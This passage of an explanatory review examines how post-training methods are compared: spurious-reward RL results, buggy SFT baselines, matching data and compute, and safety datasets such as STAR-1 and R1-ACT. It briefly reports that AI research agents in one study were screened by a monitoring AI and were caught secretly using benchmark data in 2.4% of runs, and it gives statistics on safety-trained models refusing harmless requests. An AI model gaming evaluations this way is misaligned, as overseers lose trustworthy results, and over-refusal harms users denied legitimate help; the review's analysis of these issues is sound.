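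This subtraction mixes scores from two harnesses. In the formula above, the last column assumes that h is zero. One reader objected that a better harness might add 15 points to every model's score, trained or not, in which case the original deltas would stand. Chandak and colleagues agreed that ideally all the models would be tested with the same harness, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had released no checkpoints. Their review therefore showed that the claimed gains were unproven, but not how large the real gains were.

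Some indirect evidence suggests that h is small. Oat-Zero's 7B model, which started from the same base model, scored 79.4% in the Sober Look harness, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues report for correct rewards in their own harness. Their trained model would score over 93% if a better harness added 15 points, which seems too high for a similar method on the same base model. The two training recipes differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

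### The authors' answer

In June 2025, the criticised team published further experiments. They tested the untrained model on MATH500 with five different prompts and recorded how many of its responses the parser could read.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Readable responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Sober Look | 61.6 | 93.1 |
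| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The 49.4% is therefore a real score, obtained with the prompt the model's developer recommends. Changing to the Sober Look prompt accounts for 12.2 of the 14.9 disputed points. Parsing is only part of the explanation, because the most accurate prompt, a paragraph of meaningless "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, did not produce the most parseable responses. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's post about the new results, describes the team's findings as robust across prompts. It also links to the trained models, so other researchers can now run the test that the reviewers couldn't.

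The claim of robustness applies to the final scores more than to the deltas. Shao and colleagues found that training with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts led to similar scores. But the untrained model scores 13.8 points higher with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt than with the default, so the gain with that prompt must be roughly 14 points smaller. Training with random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, only two points above the untrained model's score with the placeholder text, while correct rewards brought it almost ten points above that score.

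The team's explanation fits this reading. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 61% of the time with code and 28% of the time without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the untrained model open every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

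Shao and colleagues attribute the model's shift towards code under random rewards to clipping in GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, so with random rewards the upward and downward pushes on any response should cancel on average. But GRPO also clips updates that would move a token's probability too far from its value when the response was sampled, and they derive that this leaves a small average push towards whatever the model already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, and the results varied by chance between runs.

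Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026. They kept the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points in the abstract but added that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which is close to what the reviewers had argued. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026 also recommends that other researchers include spurious-reward baselines as controls.

A random-reward row would work rather like a placebo group in a drug trial. Subtracting the random-reward gain from the correct-reward gain cancels out the disputed base score and leaves 7.7 points on MATH500. That difference is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than either 29.1 or 14.2.

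### When do uninformative rewards work?

Random rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues also trained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains in Qwen models mainly to contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data contained the benchmark problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, that such gains depend on whether the model is already good at the task.

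They measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards, using a variant of GRPO. The tests included MATH500, the logic puzzles of SynLogic, and the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The first row of the table gives base scores, and the others give changes in percentage points.

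| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base score) | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct answer | +30.2 | +55.2 | +41.1 | +6.1 | +15.6 |
| Random | +16.7 | +26.4 | +8.7 | −5.7 | +8.8 |
| Incorrect answer | +16.2 | +33.6 | −1.5 | −6.1 | +9.6 |
| Format | +14.5 | +10.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +8.4 |

Correct rewards helped in every column. The other rewards helped mostly where pass@k was already high, as it was for Qwen on maths and for both models on Operation. An exception is that random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, though its pass@k there was low.

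The Operation results are the main evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 21% of the problems word for word, so it had probably seen many of them before. It completed none of the Operation problems, yet random and incorrect rewards still produced large gains on them. Contamination may well contribute to the MATH500 gains, but uninformative rewards can evidently raise scores without it.

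However, a low baseline could also explain some of these results. Wu and colleagues tested the models without worked examples, and pretrained models often fail to present their answers properly under that condition. The format reward alone added 14.5 points to Qwen's MATH500 score. High pass@k doesn't rule out this explanation. A model that always solves a problem but puts the answer in the required form only 40% of the time will score 40% on single attempts and 98% on pass@8. It would seem to have untapped ability, even though it only needed to learn the format.

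### A rival method trained with faulty software

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of badly trained baselines. Developers usually train reasoning models with SFT on worked solutions from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage, for example by alternating between them or adding their losses together. Several papers had reported that such methods beat both SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues found that many of these papers used SFT baselines weakened by bugs in the training software.

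The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch of examples is too large for the processor's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), and then updates the model once. To save more memory, researchers can move the optimizer, which carries out the update, to the computer's main processor, and the software must then copy the gradients there. From September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the gradients from the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches per update, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the model. Training produced no error message, and the fix moved one line of code.

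The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. SFT should average the loss over all the response tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 response tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 900 with a mean loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5, because each token in the small mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the large one. This method came from pretraining code, where it gives the correct average because every mini-batch has the same number of tokens.

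The optimizer bug affected only the SFT baselines because they were trained in OpenRLHF or a similar framework that uses DeepSpeed. The mixed-policy methods were trained in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The averaging bug was less one-sided because early versions of verl had it too.

Limozin and colleagues then fixed the bugs one at a time. In each setup, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT three times and averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

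| SFT setup | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl (separate implementation) | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Fixing the optimizer adds 5.1 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. Fixing the averaging alone adds 0.8 points, which could be chance with only three runs, although it made the training loss much steadier. The last row is the best evidence that the fixes are right, where a separately written program gets almost the same score.

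### Weak settings

Poor training settings can weaken a baseline even when the software has no bugs. The paper on SRFT, a mixed-policy method that adds the SFT and reinforcement learning losses together, trained its SFT baseline at a tenth of the learning rate the other papers used. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this baseline in working software, it averaged 48.3 with the SRFT paper's settings and 53.8 with the other papers' settings. The poor settings therefore lowered the average about as much as the two bugs combined.

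SRFT averages 55.9 on these benchmarks. Its margin over the repeated SFT baseline is 7.6 points, but it shrinks to 2.1 when the baseline has better settings. The SRFT paper reported a slightly higher score of 49.7 for its own SFT baseline, so readers of that paper would have seen a margin of 6.2 points.

### The corrected comparison

The final comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B covers five mixed-policy methods. All the methods used the same set of about 46,000 maths problems, with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

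| Method | Origin of the row | Maths | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Three new runs | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Three new runs | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | One new run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| LUFFY | Copied | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT | One new run | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| ReLIFT | Copied | not reported | 59.5 |
| SRFT | Copied | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | Copied | 51.8 | 58.4 |
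| HPT | Copied | 52.7 | 59.0 |

On maths, the repaired two-stage pipeline scores higher than every other row, and SFT alone is ahead of LUFFY, ReLIFT's new run and Prefix-RFT. The pipeline had an SFT stage plus 500 steps of reinforcement learning, while the mixed-policy methods had 500 steps in total. But a shortened version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning averaged 55.6 on maths, using an estimated 45% less computation than LUFFY. On the other tests, SRFT remains ahead by 2.6 points.

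The headline lead of 3.8 points on maths is over SRFT, whose score comes from its own paper and was measured with another team's harness. That difference may matter, because LUFFY's new run scored, coincidentally, also 3.8 points below its published result. Either the new harness gives lower scores, in which case the real lead over SRFT is probably larger, or the new LUFFY run was worse than the original. The second possibility would be the same fault that Limozin and colleagues set out to expose, except that here it would put a mixed-policy method at a disadvantage. We can't tell which explanation is right from one run per method. The pipeline's lead over LUFFY is safer, since it is almost seven points even against the published score.

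The repaired SFT model may itself be under-scored on GPQA. It gets 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions, and reinforcement learning then raises this to 40.6%. Because that training was on maths, the gain could well be another case of a model learning to finish its answers or present them properly.

The gap is much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where the pipeline averages 43.7 on five maths benchmarks and the best mixed-policy method averages 21.5. Limozin and colleagues think this is because Llama saw little maths in pretraining, so it rarely earns a reward until SFT has taught it the basics. Three of the five mixed-policy rows are again copied, and their models used a simpler prompt because earlier authors had found that Llama couldn't follow the full one. After SFT with working software, Llama followed the full prompt, so poor training may also have caused the earlier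 difficulty.

For two of the five methods, the presence of the bugs is partly an assumption, because ReLIFT hasn't released its exact SFT configuration and HPT doesn't describe its configuration in detail. None of these papers tests a mixed-policy method on a model that has already been through proper SFT, since the methods were meant to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary. Limozin and colleagues accept that such a combination might still beat the standard pipeline.

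## When have two methods used the same amount of data?

Every method in Limozin and colleagues' final comparison used the same maths problems, but the two-stage pipeline, with its separate SFT stage, trained on more responses. "Amount of data" can mean several quantities, so the methods used equal data if we count problems but not if we count responses.

### Prompts, responses, tokens and labels

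Suppose SFT, DPO and GRPO each get 1,000 prompts, and every response is 300 tokens long. Each SFT example has one response, and each DPO preference pair has two. In this example, GRPO samples eight responses per prompt, and a program checks them against an answer key.

| Invented data, one pass | Prompts | Responses | Response tokens | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
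| DPO | 1,000 | 2,000 | 600,000 | 1,000 |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,400,000 | 0 |

An author could truthfully report that all three methods used 1,000 examples. If the methods were matched on tokens instead, DPO would have 500 prompts and GRPO 125, so SFT would have the widest range of prompts. No choice of sizes makes every column equal. If human judgement is the scarce resource, it is probably best to match the number of human labels. That can differ from the number of preference labels, since GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback.

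The number of passes over the data is another separate quantity. In the invented table, methods A and B both trained for three epochs, so A processed 3,000 examples, counting repeats, and B processed 120,000. A would need 120 epochs to process as many as B, and it would still have only 1,000 different examples to learn from.

### Claims about methods, datasets and recipes

The quantities that should match depend on the claim being tested. A claim that a new loss is better than DPO's requires both losses to be tested with the same prompts, responses, labels and base model. The strict test of HyPO met this condition. SFT does not use rejected responses, so some differences are unavoidable.

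To show that a model learns more from one dataset than from another, researchers should change the examples and keep the algorithm, its settings and the base model fixed. They can match the datasets in size to compare the average value of an example, or use each dataset whole to compare the datasets as people would download them.

Comparing whole recipes requires only the same base model and the same evaluation harness, because the choice of data is part of what is being tested. Developers choosing between recipes often want this comparison. But it doesn't show which part of the recipe made the difference, so authors are wrong to credit the method on this evidence alone.

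### STAR-1 and SafeChain

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares two safety datasets. The STAR-1 dataset has 1,000 harmful requests, each with a chain of reasoning that consults a written safety policy and an answer that follows it. SafeChain, an earlier dataset, has 40,000 examples of safe reasoning. The team started with small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, then used SFT to train them on STAR-1, on all of SafeChain, or on a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain.

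In the table, safety is the average share of responses that a classifier judged safe on four benchmarks, and reasoning is the average accuracy on five. Higher is better for both.

| Training data | Safety, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.8 | 45.4 | 44.2 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 41.3 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 40.0 | 59.7 |
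| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 43.0 | 57.4 |

Training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples gives safety scores that average 25.2 points higher than training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples. But someone choosing between the two datasets could use all 40,000 examples released in SafeChain. STAR-1 still leads by 20.9 points when compared with the full dataset.

The full-size comparison would be hard to interpret alone, because it changes both the content and the size of the dataset. If training on tens of thousands of safety examples does harm, any small dataset might have won. The random subset makes such harm unlikely, because going from its 1,000 SafeChain examples to the full 40,000 raises safety slightly, by about four points.

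The reasoning scores don't support any ranking. STAR-1 scores 3.0 points higher than the full SafeChain on the smaller model and 2.3 points lower on the larger one. Wang and colleagues average the two models, get 50.2 for STAR-1 and 49.9 for SafeChain, and call the results similar. The random subset averages 51.0. Most of each gap comes from AIME 2024, where the two datasets differ by three questions out of 30 on each model, in opposite directions. Those three questions account for two points of the five-test average.

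The two sets of 1,000 examples are equal only in number. *R1-ACT* (In et al., 2025) reports an average of 1,052 tokens per example in SafeChain and 359 in STAR-1. The random SafeChain subset therefore has about three times as much text as STAR-1, which makes STAR-1's lead more impressive. But STAR-1, unlike SafeChain, has no harmless requests, so a model trained on it probably sees more refusals per 1,000 examples. That could raise its safety score regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues credit STAR-1's policy-based reasoning and careful filtering for its lead, but their comparison with SafeChain can't separate the effects of those from the effect of a larger share of harmful requests.

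### How R1-ACT chose its baselines

In and colleagues also built a dataset of 1,000 examples, in which the model restates the request, judges in one sentence whether it is harmful, and then either stops or goes on to solve the problem. They compare their method, R1-ACT, with the untrained model, both sizes of SafeChain, and STAR-1. Their table is better than most because it gives the dataset size beside every row. It also provides a second comparison of SafeChain's two sizes. At each of four model sizes, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests differs by at most 1.4 points between the full dataset and the subset.

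The size column counts examples, but the paper's efficiency claim is about tokens. R1-ACT's examples average 171 tokens, half the length of STAR-1's and a sixth the length of SafeChain's. This comparison leaves out the number of training passes over the data. The table below assumes that the STAR-1 models followed the recipe in the STAR-1 paper.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens per example | Epochs | Tokens processed | Updates to the model |
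|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 359 | 5 | 1.8 million | 40 |
| R1-ACT | 1,000 | 171 | 15 | 2.6 million | about 940 |

R1-ACT's dataset has fewer tokens than STAR-1's, but R1-ACT trains on more tokens in total. It also updates the model over twenty times as often, partly because it uses batches of 16 examples while STAR-1 uses batches of 128.

The datasets also differ in content. R1-ACT has 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In and colleagues report that their models refuse more harmful requests than STAR-1's while usually answering more harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to buy something to weed a garden. They credit the structure of the reasoning, but their ablation without the harmless examples suggests a different explanation. The figures are percentages of requests that the model complied with.

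| Training data | Harmful, 7B ↓ | Harmless, 7B ↑ | Harmful, 8B ↓ | Harmless, 8B ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 22.3 | 66.8 | 17.5 | 78.0 |
| R1-ACT without harmless examples | 4.1 | 22.4 | 7.8 | 25.2 |
| R1-ACT | 17.1 | 69.6 | 9.8 | 88.0 |

Without the 100 harmless examples, R1-ACT refuses harmless requests far more often than STAR-1 does, so its advantage on those requests depends on a kind of example that STAR-1 lacks. Wang and colleagues had already tried adding up to 915 harmless requests to STAR-1. The score for answering harmless requests rose from 68.9% to 78.1% on average over two models, and safety fell by 3.7 points. To test the reasoning structure itself, In and colleagues would have needed a version of STAR-1 with 100 harmless examples as a baseline.

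### Data outside the count

To build STAR-1's 1,000 examples, Wang and colleagues gathered 529,816 harmful requests and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and an answer for each, and GPT-4o graded the results on three criteria. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team reduced these to 1,000 to balance the topics and sources.

A developer who downloads STAR-1 needs only the final 1,000 examples, but one who wants an equivalent dataset for another language or policy needs something like the whole pipeline, including about 41,000 responses from a much stronger model and the computation to generate them. Both counts are correct, but "1,000 examples" describes only what the first developer needs.

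The team also trained models on 1,000 candidates with an average grade of 7.7 out of 10, and they scored 11.9 points lower on safety than the models trained on STAR-1. So selecting by grade does yield more useful examples. But the team's comparison has no row for all 41,000 candidates, so it can't show whether the 1,000 best examples beat the full set. That would be the most direct test of the paper's "less is more" idea.

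Responses from a stronger teacher are a form of hidden data, even when none are discarded. If one method trains on DeepSeek-R1's answers and another on the model's own, the examples can differ greatly in what they teach, even if their number is equal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) prohibited such data in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In their study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 processor and could not use data distilled from the agent or a frontier model, data generated by any larger model, or data from the benchmarks. A second AI system read each method's code before allowing it to run. If this monitoring worked, differences between the methods should not come from a better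 teacher. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs, including secret use of benchmark data, and excluded those runs.

A table can also leave out the data used to train a reward model. Suppose a team trains a reward model on 500,000 human comparisons and then uses it in reinforcement learning with 10,000 prompts. The table might list only the 10,000 prompts, although the comparisons shaped the run's rewards. A count of DPO's training data includes all its preference pairs, because DPO trains on them directly.

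Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, argue that this prevents a clean comparison between DPO and methods that use a reward model. Their method trains image generators by reinforcement learning against a reward model. If the rules allow only one reward model, they consider their method handicapped, because it can't combine several and because it learns from a distilled version of the human judgements that DPO trains on directly. But if the rules allow any combination of reward models, their method learns indirectly from human judgements that DPO was not trained on.

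This is a dilemma for comparing recipes. Training the reward model on exactly the pairs used for DPO gives a cleaner comparison of methods. Both methods then have the same human labels, and whatever the reward model fails to learn from them counts as a weakness of the reward-based method.

Lee and Ye chose the first rule and trained with a single reward model, PickScore. They say this puts their method at a disadvantage, but PickScore is also one of the four metrics in the comparison, so their method was trained on part of the test. The rows for rival methods come from other papers, and the base model's score on another metric, HPSv2, ranges from 0.238 to 0.271 between papers. SSPO has the largest gain on HPSv2, 0.034, mainly because its paper reports the lowest base score. Its final score of 0.272 is near the low end of the results, which range from 0.271 to 0.276. Lee and Ye point this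 out and advise caution.

### Earlier practice on the test task

Models see some relevant data long before the methods in the table are applied. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had gone through SFT on the same dataset. On the MATH benchmark, the Llama model scored 12.1% and the Qwen model 36.2%. The most likely reason for this gap is that Qwen's pretraining included far more maths.

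Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (ICLR 2025). Training on the test task means training a model on the same kind of questions as the test, such as multiple-choice questions on school subjects before a test like MMLU. It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any of the test questions. It is legitimate, but developers do different amounts of it and rarely disclose how much.

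Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. With enough of this data, differences in the models' earlier training on similar data should matter much less. Before this adjustment, newer models scored higher than older ones pretrained with similar amounts of computation. Most of that advantage disappeared after the adjustment, so it had apparently come more from better preparation for the tests than from better general ability.

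In a table of alignment methods, a base model's earlier training on the task matters most when the rows start from different base models. A method can look weak because its base model had already been trained on the task, or strong because its base model had never been trained on the format. When all the rows share a base model, that earlier training is the same for each, so differences between them can come only from what happened afterwards. The remedy of fine-tuning on examples of the task is harder to apply to safety tests, since fine-tuning a model on examples of refusal would change the behaviour that the test measures.

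### Fixing the algorithm and varying the data

Djuhera and colleagues trained each model with DPO, kept the settings constant and changed only the preference dataset, whereas method papers usually hold the data fixed and change the algorithm. They also built a new dataset, UltraMix, from parts of the five existing ones. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
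|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

On Llama, the gain from DPO ranges from almost nothing to nearly six points, depending on the data. This fits Lambert's view that the data matters more than the choice among DPO's variants. So a reader learns very little from "DPO" in a row label unless the dataset is named too.

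The datasets differ in size as well as content. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and the ORPO mixture about 40,000, so TuluDPO may be ahead partly because it is larger. Size can't explain why UltraMix beats TuluDPO, since the final version of UltraMix is 30% smaller.

UltraMix consists mostly of pairs with a well-written prompt and a preferred response that an independent reward model also scored higher. In four of the five original datasets, the reward model disagreed with the label on 20% to 30% of pairs. If the reward model is right, the number of pairs considerably overstates how much useful preference data these datasets contain. The filter also relies on data that a count of pairs leaves out, because the reward model's developers had trained it on other preference datasets.

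The first version of UltraMix beat TuluDPO on six of the eight models tested, always by less than a point. On Llama it led by 0.2 points, but TuluDPO is slightly ahead if TruthfulQA is excluded. Even UltraMix's small lead is doubtful, because some of its data comes from UltraFeedback, which is reportedly contaminated.

Djuhera and colleagues then looked at where the first version had fallen short, mainly in coding and instruction following. They added 20,000 pairs chosen to strengthen those two skills and maths, and tested again on the same benchmarks. The final version beats TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. However, the team had used the test scores to decide what to add, so some of the gain is likely to be practice on the test task. Measuring how much would require benchmarks that played no part in the selection.

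### Dataset size among the automated researchers' methods

The automated researchers proposed many methods and chose the training data for each. Chen and colleagues found that methods with larger training sets did not tend to score higher.

This result is observational, since the agents chose their dataset sizes and nobody assigned them at random. An agent that chose a larger dataset could also have changed the loss or the type of example. Agents may have used more data when a problem was hard to fix, which would hide any benefit from the extra examples. And since every method had about 30 minutes of training, one with more examples had time for fewer passes over them. An experiment to test the effect of size would train a single method on random subsets of one dataset, as Wang and colleagues did with SafeChain at two sizes.

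In a separate trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the result came close to the released model's scores on the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues note that the alignment stages of published pipelines for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data. But those pipelines have to teach a model much more than how to avoid the ten measured kinds of misbehaviour, and the count of 2,400 excludes any data used to train the checkpoint before the agents started.

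## When have two methods used the same amount of compute?

Reinforcement learning can take more than ten times as much computation as SFT on the same prompts, because it requires generating and scoring several responses to each prompt, while SFT trains on one existing response. Papers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, or in GPU-hours, the hours of processor time a run uses. The two measures can give quite different ratios for the same pair of methods.

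### Counting operations

Running D tokens through a model with N parameters, called a forward pass, takes about 2ND operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about 6ND operations in total. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratios to compare post-training methods. The rule also works for pretraining. For DeepSeek LLM 67B, *open vs closed frontier*, a table of models compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, gives 67 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens × 6, or 8 × 10²³ operations.

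Suppose a team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts, and each prompt and response together total 1,000 tokens. SFT processes 10 million tokens. DPO processes 20 million because each prompt has two responses, and a frozen reference model also needs a forward pass over all of them. GRPO with eight responses per prompt processes 80 million tokens three times. The model generates them, a reference model scores them for a penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, and the model trains on them.

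| Invented run (10¹⁷ operations) | Generation | Reference model | Training | Total | Multiple of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1 |
| DPO | 0 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | 11.2 | 11.2 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 13.3 |

When both methods train on the same 10,000 prompts, GRPO uses 13 times as much compute as SFT. To match it, the SFT team could train on about 133,000 prompts, or go through the original 10,000 13 times.

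These totals assume one pass over the data, a reference model of the same size, and a program that checks GRPO's answers with negligible compute. They also leave out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By Besta and colleagues' formula, it adds about 2% at 1,000 tokens for a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but about 60% at 32,000 tokens. The simple rule is therefore less accurate for models that write long chains of reasoning.

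Small changes to the recipe also affect compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of GRPO without the drift penalty, which several large developers also omit. Omitting the penalty removes the reference model's forward pass and lowers the multiple from 13 to 11. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, normally uses a learned reward model and also trains a critic, a model that predicts future rewards. If all four models have 7 billion parameters and PPO also samples eight responses per prompt, it needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, twice as many as GRPO.

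### Operations and hours

Generation makes up a fifth of GRPO's operations in the example but can easily take most of the time. In training, the model processes all 1,000 tokens of a sequence at once, because the text already exists. When it generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so every new token requires a separate forward pass. Each pass reads the model's weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

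Suppose a processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training and scoring, but only a tenth of that in generation. SFT then takes 18 minutes, DPO takes 47 minutes, and GRPO takes almost 11 hours, including nearly eight for generation. GRPO uses 13 times as many operations as SFT but takes 37 times as long. The tenfold slowdown is invented, and the real figure depends on the software, the number of responses generated together and how much their lengths vary.

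Better scheduling can recover some of the lost time. Besta and colleagues note that finished responses can be scored while the model is still writing longer ones. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of running generation and training in parallel. With the one that left processors idle less often, the model improved much faster per GPU-hour and reached a similar final level. Measuring compute in GPU-hours would make this software advantage look like a benefit of the alignment method, whereas measuring it in operations would leave most of the advantage out.

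The amount of compute in an hour also depends on the processor. Khatri and colleagues used Nvidia GB200s, while the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had 30 minutes on an H200, so a reader can't compare the two budgets without converting them to a common unit.

### Costs that papers often leave out

The figures above cover one successful run of the final method. A paper that reports only this run leaves out any compute used to prepare the data and rewards, and any used in failed runs.

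Generating training data can take more compute than training on it. The STAR-1 team kept only 1,000 of roughly 41,000 answers from the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. If the rejected answers were as long as the ones they kept, the teacher generated nearly 15 million tokens, while the student processed 1.8 million in training. Even if the teacher had been no larger than the 7-billion-parameter student, generating those tokens would have taken 2.7 times as many operations as the training, and DeepSeek-R1 is much larger. DPO also needs responses to train on, but Besta and colleagues leave the compute for generating them out of DPO's total because they are generated before training begins.

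Replacing the answer checker in the GRPO example with a reward model of the same size adds 20% to the run's operations. Training that reward model can take far more. With the 500,000 comparisons imagined in the previous section, each containing two 1,000-token responses, training takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about seven and a half times as many as the whole GRPO run.

Results tables rarely include failed and exploratory runs. Khatri and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and the whole study took more than 400,000, so reporting only the largest run would have left out at least three quarters of the computation.

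Some methods also increase the compute needed to use the model after training. If training makes a 7-billion-parameter model's answers 2,000 tokens longer, each answer takes an extra 2.8 × 10¹³ operations. After 200,000 answers, the extra operations equal those used in the whole GRPO run. Readers can miss this increase if a table reports accuracy without answer length.

Sampling several answers at test time has a similar effect. In *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), one 4-billion-parameter model averaged 22.0% on maths after SFT and 27.8% after reinforcement learning. Sampling 16 answers and taking the most common one raised the score to 34.8%. Voting added more than reinforcement learning did, but used 16 times as much compute per question. A table that allowed voting for one method but not another would be comparing different amounts of compute, even if both methods used the same amount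 in training.

### The tuning budget

Researchers usually try several settings, such as different learning rates, and report the best score. The more they try, the higher the best score tends to be, even if the method stays the same. If F(v) is the probability that a randomly chosen setting scores v or less, the probability that the best of n independent trials scores v or less is F(v)ⁿ. The expected best score is the mean of that distribution, and it rises with n.

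Suppose a method's scores over all reasonable settings follow a bell curve with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Trials (invented example) | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 56.1 |
| 16 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 58.5 |

A team that ran 50 trials of its own method and four of an equally good rival would expect its own best score to be 2.4 points higher. If the trials differ because some settings really are better, the gain is real, but it reflects the search as much as the method. If they differ only by chance, choosing the highest score selects lucky runs, and the gain will disappear on a new test.

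*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected best score on held-out data against the number of trials, and gave a way to estimate the whole curve from the trials a team has already run. It also identified published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with a larger or smaller budget. One method may do well at its first few settings while another needs a long search to reach a higher score, so neither is better at every budget.

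Recent papers differ in how much of this they report. Yuan and colleagues give the size of their search only for the methods they trained. Khatri and colleagues report how sensitive two loss functions are to tuning. They say that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, can eventually match CISPO, the loss they chose, if it is carefully tuned, but that CISPO works well over a much wider range of one important setting. CISPO is therefore the better choice for a team that can run only a few trials.

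A full search is practical for SFT or DPO on a small model, but much less so for long reinforcement learning runs. In Khatri and colleagues' main set of comparisons, each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, so trying 50 settings at that scale would have taken 800,000 GPU-hours, about twice as many as their entire study used.

### PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit

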